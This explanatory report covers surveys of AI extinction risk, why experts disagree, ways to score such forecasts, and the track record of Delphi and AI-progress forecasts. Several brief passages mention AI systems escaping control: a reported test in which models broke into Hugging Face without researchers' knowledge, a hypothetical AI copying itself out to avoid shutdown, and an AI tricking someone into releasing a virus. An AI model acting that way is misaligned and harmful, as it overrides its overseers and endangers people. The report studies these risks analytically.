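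The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly adapted version of AI Impacts' main question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who spend an evening on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most, but the difference could also arise because the audience answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

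### Why the experts disagree

Individual researchers differ even more than the panels do. Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tried to explain these differences by surveying 111 AI professionals on their beliefs about AI and their knowledge of AI safety concepts.

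Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may be impossible to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

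The clusters' views overlap, however. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

People in the "tool" cluster also tended to know less about safety research. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

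The evidence that learning about AI safety makes experts more worried is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may instead lead people to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and found no significant change in their views. The safety researchers, by far the most worried group, probably numbered only seven or eight, judging by the published percentages and averages. Most came from the fellowship that supported the survey.

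The tournament is also evidence against unfamiliarity with the arguments as the main explanation, since the superforecasters had months to hear them and still gave a very low estimate. But Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, which fits Field's account. Familiarity may explain some of the differences among AI researchers without explaining why superforecasters differ from specialists.

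Disagreement about the speed of progress doesn't seem to explain that gap either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. These superforecasters weren't necessarily the ones who took part in 2022, but the result shows that skilled forecasters can expect fast progress without being more alarmed than specialists.

Experts who agree on when AGI will arrive may still give very different odds of extinction if they disagree about what a very capable system could do in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says he can easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the work depends on the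 right sequence, temperature and environment, and would more likely fail.

### Indirect tests of an extinction forecast

If humanity survives to 2100, the AI specialists' 3% forecast of extinction from AI would get a Brier score of 0.03² = 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would get 0.0038² = 0.000014. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters would outscore the specialists, but a forecast of 0% would score better still, even if humanity had survived by luck. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores, so the lowest forecast gets the best score in every case where the forecasts can be scored.

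**Near-term indicator questions** are about smaller events that would happen sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. If a panel in 2025 had estimated the chance of such a breach, its forecast could now be scored. This would show who understands how current systems behave, but not who is right about extinction, because Larsen and Xing could both have expected the breach and still disagree about the virus.

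**Conditional questions** connect the indicator to the larger risk. Suppose an expert called Maya puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%. She is asked about this event: by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator finds that a leading AI system copied itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down. She thinks this has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, she would raise her extinction estimate to 13%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 3%. These answers fit together, since

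0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.

Her colleague Tom puts the extinction risk at 0.5% and the chance of the event at 10%. He would move to 1.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't, which is also consistent with his current estimate (0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5). The event would nearly triple both estimates, but Maya's would still be about nine times Tom's. A question on which they expect to react differently would be more useful for settling their argument. McCaslin and colleagues designed their questions to shift estimates like these.

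In 2031, an organiser could score Maya's 20% but not her 13%, which only describes how she would react. She might also find reasons not to change her mind. Still, writing the number down makes it harder for her to claim later that the event was never important.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions about policies, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of disaster alone whether a particular action would reduce it. The answers can mislead, though, because governments are more likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident. An expert might therefore give a higher risk for futures with a halt than for those without one, even if she thinks halting helps.

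**Coherence checks** test whether a person's answers can all be right. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100, or than a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2050. If Maya had said 30% and 4% in the example above, her overall estimate should have been 9.2%, so she would have had to change at least one of her answers.

The results of a consistency check can be hard to interpret. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% both for extinction or disempowerment at any time and for the same outcome within 100 years. Those answers are consistent if researchers think nearly all the danger falls in the next century, but they may have ignored the deadline. Consistent answers can also be badly wrong. Estimates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% for three successive deadlines pass the check, and so do estimates of 20%, 40% and 60%.

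**Reciprocal scoring** rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will answer. If Maya predicts that the other group's median will be 2% and it turns out to be 0.4%, her error is 1.6 percentage points, which an organiser can calculate the same week. If both groups think the best way to predict each other is to work out the true risk, they have a reason to think carefully about a question that will never be scored. The method can also show whether people understand the views of those they disagree with.

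The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement even when the group is wrong. If Maya has seen an unpublished test result that makes her believe the risk is 8%, but she expects the other group to say 1%, she can expect to score better by writing 1%. The method would then hide the information an organiser wants from an expert.

### The case for and against publishing the numbers

The main argument for publishing numerical estimates is that they make disagreement visible. A superforecaster and an AI researcher could both say that AI "might be dangerous", and nobody would notice that one means a 0.4% risk and the other 25%. With numbers, researchers can ask whether the gap comes from facts, theories or values. Sarma and colleagues consider this analysis more useful to decision-makers than a consensus.

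Critics reply that the figures look more scientific than they are. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they are vague intuitions behind a "facade of quantification", since no validated model produces them. It adds that a government has to explain costly rules to the public, and can't do so if the forecaster can't explain the probability. One of the essay's two authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so the objection isn't to forecasting in general. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

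The objection is strong against a single figure quoted alone but weaker against a full range of answers published with the exact question, because a spread from 1% to 25% across only the middle half of researchers does not look precise. The range may also be enough for some decisions. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay argues that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, which is to reduce them by a few orders of magnitude. But that argument doesn't help someone trying to decide whether the risk is 2% or one in a million.

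A risk estimate also does not settle what to do. In the December 2024 survey, where about half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, 34% preferred faster AI progress over the next five years, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. More researchers in the 2024 survey were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

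Published estimates can also influence later ones. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' main question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' answers, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasts or similar sources. Kauk therefore thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

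The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. The Institute says the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark. However, the models search the web before they answer, so they could easily find the panels' own estimates. They also have to list their key sources, which should help the Institute check how often that happens.

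## How accurate have long-range Delphi forecasts of technology been?

Long-range Delphi panels have been fairly good at naming technologies that people would develop, but much worse at saying when. In the largest record, from Japan, judges found that around 70% of the topics in five old surveys had come about at least in part. But about 20 years after each survey, only 10 to 28% had come about in full.

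### The RAND forecasts of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes one of the first attempts to use Delphi to forecast the distant future. (Theodore Gordon later helped to invent the Real-Time Delphi.) Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, with only 14 or 15 replies in a typical round. For most technologies, the experts estimated the year by which each had an even chance of being achieved.

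One of the automation panel's questions resembles today's questions about AGI. Its first version asked about "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". They later added that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median answer was 1995 for the second version and 1990 for the third, and the middle half of the final answers fell between 1984 and 2000.

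No computer could do this by 2000. The panel had also agreed more closely than usual about the IQ machine, with the middle half of the answers covering 16 years. On average, the middle half covered about as many years as lay between the study and the median date, which in this case would have been 26.

The new wording was clearer, which Gordon and Helmer present as the reason for the narrower range, but it also described a much smaller achievement. A machine could do well on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on Earth. Even the clearer version is hard to check today. Current AI models can read IQ test questions and diagrams, but whether one has scored above 150 depends on which test counts and whether the model saw similar questions in training.

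The table compares seven of the forecasts with what happened. Those on fusion and genes come from the science panel, and the rest come from the automation panel.

| Event | Median year (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 (1970–1977) | Not literally: controllers lost a Malaysian airliner in 2014 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by managers and national planners | 1979 (1977–1997) | Unclear, as "widespread" has no threshold |
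| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station yet |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not by 2000 |
| Doctors can correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Roughly on time: doctors reported success against an inherited immune disorder in 2000 |
| Direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Implants help some paralysed people, but don't extend intelligence |
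| International agreements use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 (2018–2100) | No such agreements |

Other forecasts are harder to score. The science panel expected reliable weather forecasts by about 1975, but reliability depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. It also expected people to make wide use of drugs that change their personality by 1983. Antidepressants are now common, but people take them to treat an illness, so judges might disagree about whether this forecast came true. The median date for this item had been 2050 in the second questionnaire and 2000 in the third. Gordon and Helmer reworded the item each time and the panel's membership also changed, so the 67-year shift is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

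They admit that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual change. They thought some ambiguity was unavoidable because experts wouldn't put up with questions written like legal contracts.

The study can therefore look quite successful if it is judged generously. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an article on RAND's website, Bauman (2020) counts oral contraception and automatic translation among the predictions that came true. But the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. The automation panel expected grammatically correct translation by the late 1970s, and free online translators were still making basic grammatical mistakes 30 years later.

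Bauman counts the population forecast as a clear miss. The experts expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020. Gordon and Helmer had wondered whether the forecast would have stayed so low if the panel had spent another round or two examining the reasons for it.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971, asking experts about developments over the next 30 years. As part of the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels classified each topic from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Those five surveys contained 4,320 topics, some of them repeated, and about 70% were at least partly realised.

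In that total, forecasts from the older surveys have had more time to come true. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by 未来工学研究所 (Institute for Future Engineering), offers a fairer comparison by giving the results about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
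| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, though the experts may not have become worse at forecasting. Yokoo says that the surveys gradually took in more fundamental science, which may take longer to produce results. The assessments also took place years apart, so the later judges may have been stricter.

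The choice of topics probably raised the 1971 survey's success rate. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) assessed only 530 of the survey's 644 topics. It included those that experts had expected to come true before 1991 and, apparently, later-dated ones only if they had already come true. If there were 50 of these later-dated topics, the success rate among the topics that were actually due would have been 60% instead of 64%.

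The judges in 2009 relied on their own assessment of each topic. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a more careful procedure for surveys from the 1990s. The institute's staff looked for published evidence that a topic had been realised, and sent experts questionnaires about topics the staff couldn't assess objectively.

None of the percentages shows whether the dates were right. Yokoo didn't compare expected and actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology was realised. One that arrived 15 years late therefore counts as much as one that arrived on time.

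Individual topics show errors in both directions. Experts nearly always expected a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body in about 15 to 20 years. In 1977, they expected a practical method by 1993. In 1982, they expected an effective treatment by 1999 or 2003, depending on which of two groups of specialists was asked. In 1987, the two groups expected it by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, experts expected it in 2023, with general clinical use in 2032.

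Cloning came sooner than experts expected. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts had predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Experts in the 1971 survey had been much closer, giving 2000 as the date for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide the views of a minority who expect a breakthrough.

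### Why "partly realised" isn't a calibration score

The Japanese results are based on the years that experts gave, so "70% realised" does not mean that the panels were right 70% of the time. Nor does it measure calibration, which compares outcomes with stated probabilities.

Whether a panel looks too optimistic or too cautious can depend on how partly realised inventions are counted. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 inventions an even chance of arriving by 2010. In 2010, judges find that 10 have arrived fully, 58 partly and 32 not at all, the same shares as for Japan's 1992 survey. If the panel was well calibrated, about 50 should have arrived. The panel was far too optimistic if only the 10 full arrivals count, but too cautious if the partial ones are included, for a total of 68.

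Judges can also apply the label "partly realised" very generously. In 1992, Japanese experts expected artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. The judges decided that this had already partly happened by the end of 2009. They gave the same verdict on space tourism around the Earth, although only a handful of people had paid for a trip by then. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came about more than five years early, all of which the judges considered only partly realised.

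The RAND study's data are more suitable because several of its panels gave both the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening and the year by which they were 90% confident it would have happened. The second date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the first, so a panel that gave an event even odds by 1984 would typically have given it a 90% chance by 2000. If the experts were well calibrated, about half the events should have happened by the first date and about 90% by the second.

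Anyone scoring the forecasts this way would first have to discard the ambiguous items and also allow for events that depend on one another. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened. A single decision to spend less on crewed space travel could have prevented all three, so they aren't three independent errors.

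A high success rate may also mean only that the forecasts were easy. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy raises this problem in its review of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by 2000. Judges later assessed the list, but nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation was, so it is hard to tell whether Kahn and Wiener had unusual foresight or mostly listed things that any informed person would have expected.

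### What separates the hits from the misses

Forecasts for the near future tend to do better. Yokoo found that topics were realised more often when experts had expected them soon. The RAND space panel's median date for a crewed Moon landing was between 1968 and 1970, and the landing took place in 1969. However, Gordon and Helmer point out that the space experts could rely on a firm official timetable. Such a forecast mostly tests whether a funded programme will keep to its schedule. The panel had much less information on which to base its forecast for the Moon base.

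Results also vary by field. In the 1992 Japanese survey, experts expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but judges considered 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised early. Yokoo suspects that people assume any ambitious goal in medicine must take a long time.

Experts on automation have often made the opposite mistake. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes a paper on a manufacturing Delphi that produced a good consensus on 94 events. The median date for fully automating and optimising complete factories was 1985, but 40 years later most factories still need workers. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that when the organisers of a 1969 Delphi went back to the participants several years later, the forecasts had proved too optimistic and many participants were thoroughly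 disillusioned with the project.

Forecasters also find it harder to predict how a technology will affect society than whether it will work. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. These predictions came from individuals rather than Delphi panels, but some of the panels had the same difficulty. For example, the 1992 Japanese survey included a forecast that organ transplants in Japan would approach European and American levels by 2001. Surgeons already knew how to do the operations, and according to Yokoo the obstacles were social.

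Wise also found that specialists in a field did no better than other people at predicting its future, and that general technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. This weakens the case for choosing panel members for their knowledge of a subject. A Delphi might still improve on members' individual guesses by having them exchange reasons, as some laboratory tests suggest, but those tests didn't include forecasts 30 years ahead.

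Precise wording makes a forecast easier to judge, but also more likely to be judged wrong. The 1971 Japanese survey included a forecast of solar cell materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, which judges counted as realised. The 1987 and 1992 surveys specified large cells of the same efficiency made from *amorphous* silicon, and judges counted these forecasts as unrealised. By the ninth survey, the organisers had stopped specifying the material. The 1971 forecast was more informative for someone who only wanted to know whether efficient solar cells were coming, although the 1987 and 1992 forecasts left less room for argument.

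A success rate also leaves out anything the organisers never asked about. Even a panel that is right about many separate technologies can give a government little idea of which one will matter most. Japan's surveys included many services that people now use over the internet, such as a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels, which the 1971 experts expected by 1980. But *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* describes criticism that Japan lacked a national vision of how mobile phones and smartphones would become the core of the electronics industry.

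*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* defends inaccurate forecasts on the grounds that they should help people distinguish genuine uncertainty from uncertainty they could avoid. By this standard, the RAND panel's forecast of a link between brain and computer was useful, because its range of 1985 to 2600 made it obvious that nobody knew the date. The forecast of a machine that would score highly on an IQ test doesn't meet even this standard, because a planner in 1964 could reasonably have concluded that the date was known to within a decade or so.

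### The Millennium Project's earlier work

The Millennium Project's study of work and technology up to 2050 can't yet be judged for accuracy because its target year is 24 years away. Its main products were also scenarios and proposed actions, which can't be scored like forecasts.

Some parts of such a study can be checked earlier. If a scenario has a government introducing a basic income in 2030, outside judges could record whether any government did. But they would also need to know how likely the writers thought it was, because people often put unlikely events in scenarios on purpose. The organisation's early Real-Time Delphi on energy would be a better study to check first, since it collected forecasts.

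## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been so far?

Researchers who forecast 32 specific AI abilities in 2016 were fairly accurate. Panels questioned since 2021 have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Nobody can score the large surveys' dates for AGI yet, because they are still in the future.

### Is AGI always 20 years away?

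Critics often complain that AI experts always put human-level AI about 20 years away. Some people have expected too much too soon. In 1964, RAND's automation panel thought a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive in 2026 "for sure", a claim that can be checked at the end of 2026.

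Expert surveys have no record of failed AGI dates. In the 19 surveys Zhang and colleagues counted, every group forecast was later than 2030. They also cite a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, "of varying levels of quality". Among so many, it is easy to find some that failed, or some that put human-level AI 20 years away.

AI Impacts' own surveys also don't fit the complaint that researchers always say 20 years. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and the end of 2024, whereas a constant 20-year forecast would have moved it a year later each year. The latest expected wait is close to 20 years, but the earlier ones were longer.

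### The task forecasts of 2016

In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Each participant saw only a random selection of the survey's questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

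Levermore (2023) checked the list of tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the extra year in the question, he compared what AI had publicly achieved by then with the chances researchers had given for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine.

| Chance the researchers gave (median) | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
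|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

This is roughly what good calibration looks like, though there are too few tasks in the last two rows to say much.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded the forecasts down to 50% or 10%, or up to 10% if they were lower. That leaves 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, seven at 50%, and one at 90%, which also happened:

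(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21.

A score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 that answering 50% to everything would have earned. This is partly because of rounding. If the 20 tasks in the second row had counted as 20% forecasts instead of 10%, the score would have been 0.19. Levermore also tried multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, which worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. So the 2016 researchers' predicted dates weren't consistently too late or too early.

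They were wrong about individual tasks in both directions, as these examples show.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Levermore's verdict in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Achieved, at least three years early |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2021 | Achieved, so roughly on time or early |
| Win at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not achieved, so at least two years late |

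Levermore found that AI had generally advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, the median forecast for when AI would fold laundry as well as a person was late 2021, but it still couldn't do so in 2023.

Levermore's verdicts involve some judgement, and he thought the true number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. One task, beating professional players at every Atari game, had a median forecast of 2026. Levermore marked it as not achieved, but an earlier post by the survey's organisers, *Atari early*, had already counted it as achieved early. The post also mentions that the website of an *Angry Birds* contest cited the survey to press developers to do better. Forecasts can therefore affect the events they predict, although in this case developers evidently didn't improve fast enough.

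GPT-4 came out just after Levermore's cut-off date. In a note to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the LessWrong version of his analysis, he explains that he didn't change his verdicts for it, although its abilities seemed to have been complete by February. It might have changed, for example, his verdict on writing a high-school essay that would get high marks, for which the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2023.

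According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers in AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so their forecasts for this task may have been worse than those of researchers surveyed six years earlier.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, best known for its estimates of extinction risk, also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance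 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups had very poor Brier scores on the olympiad question, (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters. These scores also make the two groups look more alike than they were. The experts thought the gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the Brier score changes little between one very low probability and another.

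*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an earlier contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI progress better than experts did. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had the forecasters predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They expected too little progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but experts underestimated it even more.

Across all 38 of the tournament's questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities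 that change slowly.

Pooling the forecasts made them much more accurate. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the gap between a middling participant and one in the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A government that wants a short-term forecast of something with a steady trend may therefore gain little from a panel. It needs a panel more when the trend might break, but that is also when a good record on slow-moving questions is least reassuring.

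### The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel produced a similar result on a programming test. In late 2025, the organisers asked experts to forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says this suggests the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress in the best AI systems.

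However, the result comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on the article. The 14% that experts expected would have been about two, so they were off by three problems. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. The 33% is for the set from the third quarter of 2025, and the test's problems change over time, so AI could score lower on a later set. The forecast will still count as too low, because the question is about the best score achieved.

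Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. He reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. He may be using a different problem set from the institute, but the forecast was too low by either figure.

Todd, a panel member, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a reason to notice evidence of fast progress, but his own forecasts were among those that were too low.

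The largest error may be in mathematical research. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians may need several years to validate it fully, so it is too early to score the forecast. If the proof holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late for an event that happened less than two years after the survey. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

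The panel's forecasts of how people use AI were also too low, but by less. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

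### Forecasts that expected too much

Experts don't underestimate every technology. In the persuasion tournament, they were much too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters were also too optimistic, but less so.

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
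| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both the AI and the climate technology questions, which made them look better on AI and worse on climate technology. Perhaps they knew more about AI, but people who work on any technology may tend to be hopeful about it. In that case, the experts did better on the AI questions largely because AI happened to progress quickly.

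Some forecasts of AI have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a small group of forecasters, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Two of those forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In the original grading, weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category of predictions, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

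Even this scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It put the figure at $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd. He thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, but by his estimate, events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, up to three times as long.

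Individuals have also overestimated progress on benchmarks. One forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions* expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by the end of the year, but the best score listed there was 37.2%. One person's guess is much weaker evidence than a panel's median, however.

### What a few surprises can show

The persuasion tournament's four AI results look like four separate failures, but they may be closer to one. Imagine a single forecaster who gave the superforecasters' four probabilities. If the results were independent of one another, the chance of all four happening would be

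0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. Nobody could call such a forecaster well calibrated.

However, the results weren't independent, because better language models raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. If the forecaster thought that very fast progress in language models would produce all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. With the experts' figures, the chance would be about 0.2% if the results were independent, but could be as high as 8.6% if they weren't. An event with an 8.6% chance is surprising, but it doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

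Forecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's 2021 contest and again in the follow-up contest, when they could have learned from the first. So did those in the 2022 tournament and on the 2025 panel. Misses in different years are better evidence of a tendency to underestimate progress than several misses in the same year. One long run of fast progress could still explain much of this pattern, but by 2025 panel members had seen several earlier forecasts prove too low, and most of them still underestimated progress.

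The choice of questions also makes such errors more likely. Organisers have little reason to ask about tests that AI already passes, so benchmark questions tend to be about tests with low scores, which have much more room to rise than to fall. A panel might have done better on a broader set of questions, such as how many people will use a robot at home or whether companies will cancel their AI projects.

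Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an AI forecasting tournament that the website Metaculus ran from December 2018 to December 2019 with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress. The participants' average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions with known outcomes, which looks better than the 0.21 for the 2016 tasks. But many questions were still open, and the ones that closed early may have been easier. If only one in ten events on a list happens, a forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance scores 0.09 without knowing which events are more likely.

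### What the errors mean for AGI dates

If experts keep underestimating AI's test scores, that suggests their AGI dates are too late. How late depends on the kind of mistake they are making. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts currently give a median date of 2050, which is 24 years after they answered.

Expert forecasts may be late by a fixed number of years. The median expert expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and it did so about five years early. Moving the AGI forecast of 2050 by the same amount gives 2045. If progress is instead 1.5 times as fast as experts think, 24 years of expected progress would take 16, which gives 2042. The test scores might also not measure progress on the hardest parts of AGI, in which case the 2050 forecast needn't change. Nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth, and the first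 relies on a gap of a few programming problems.

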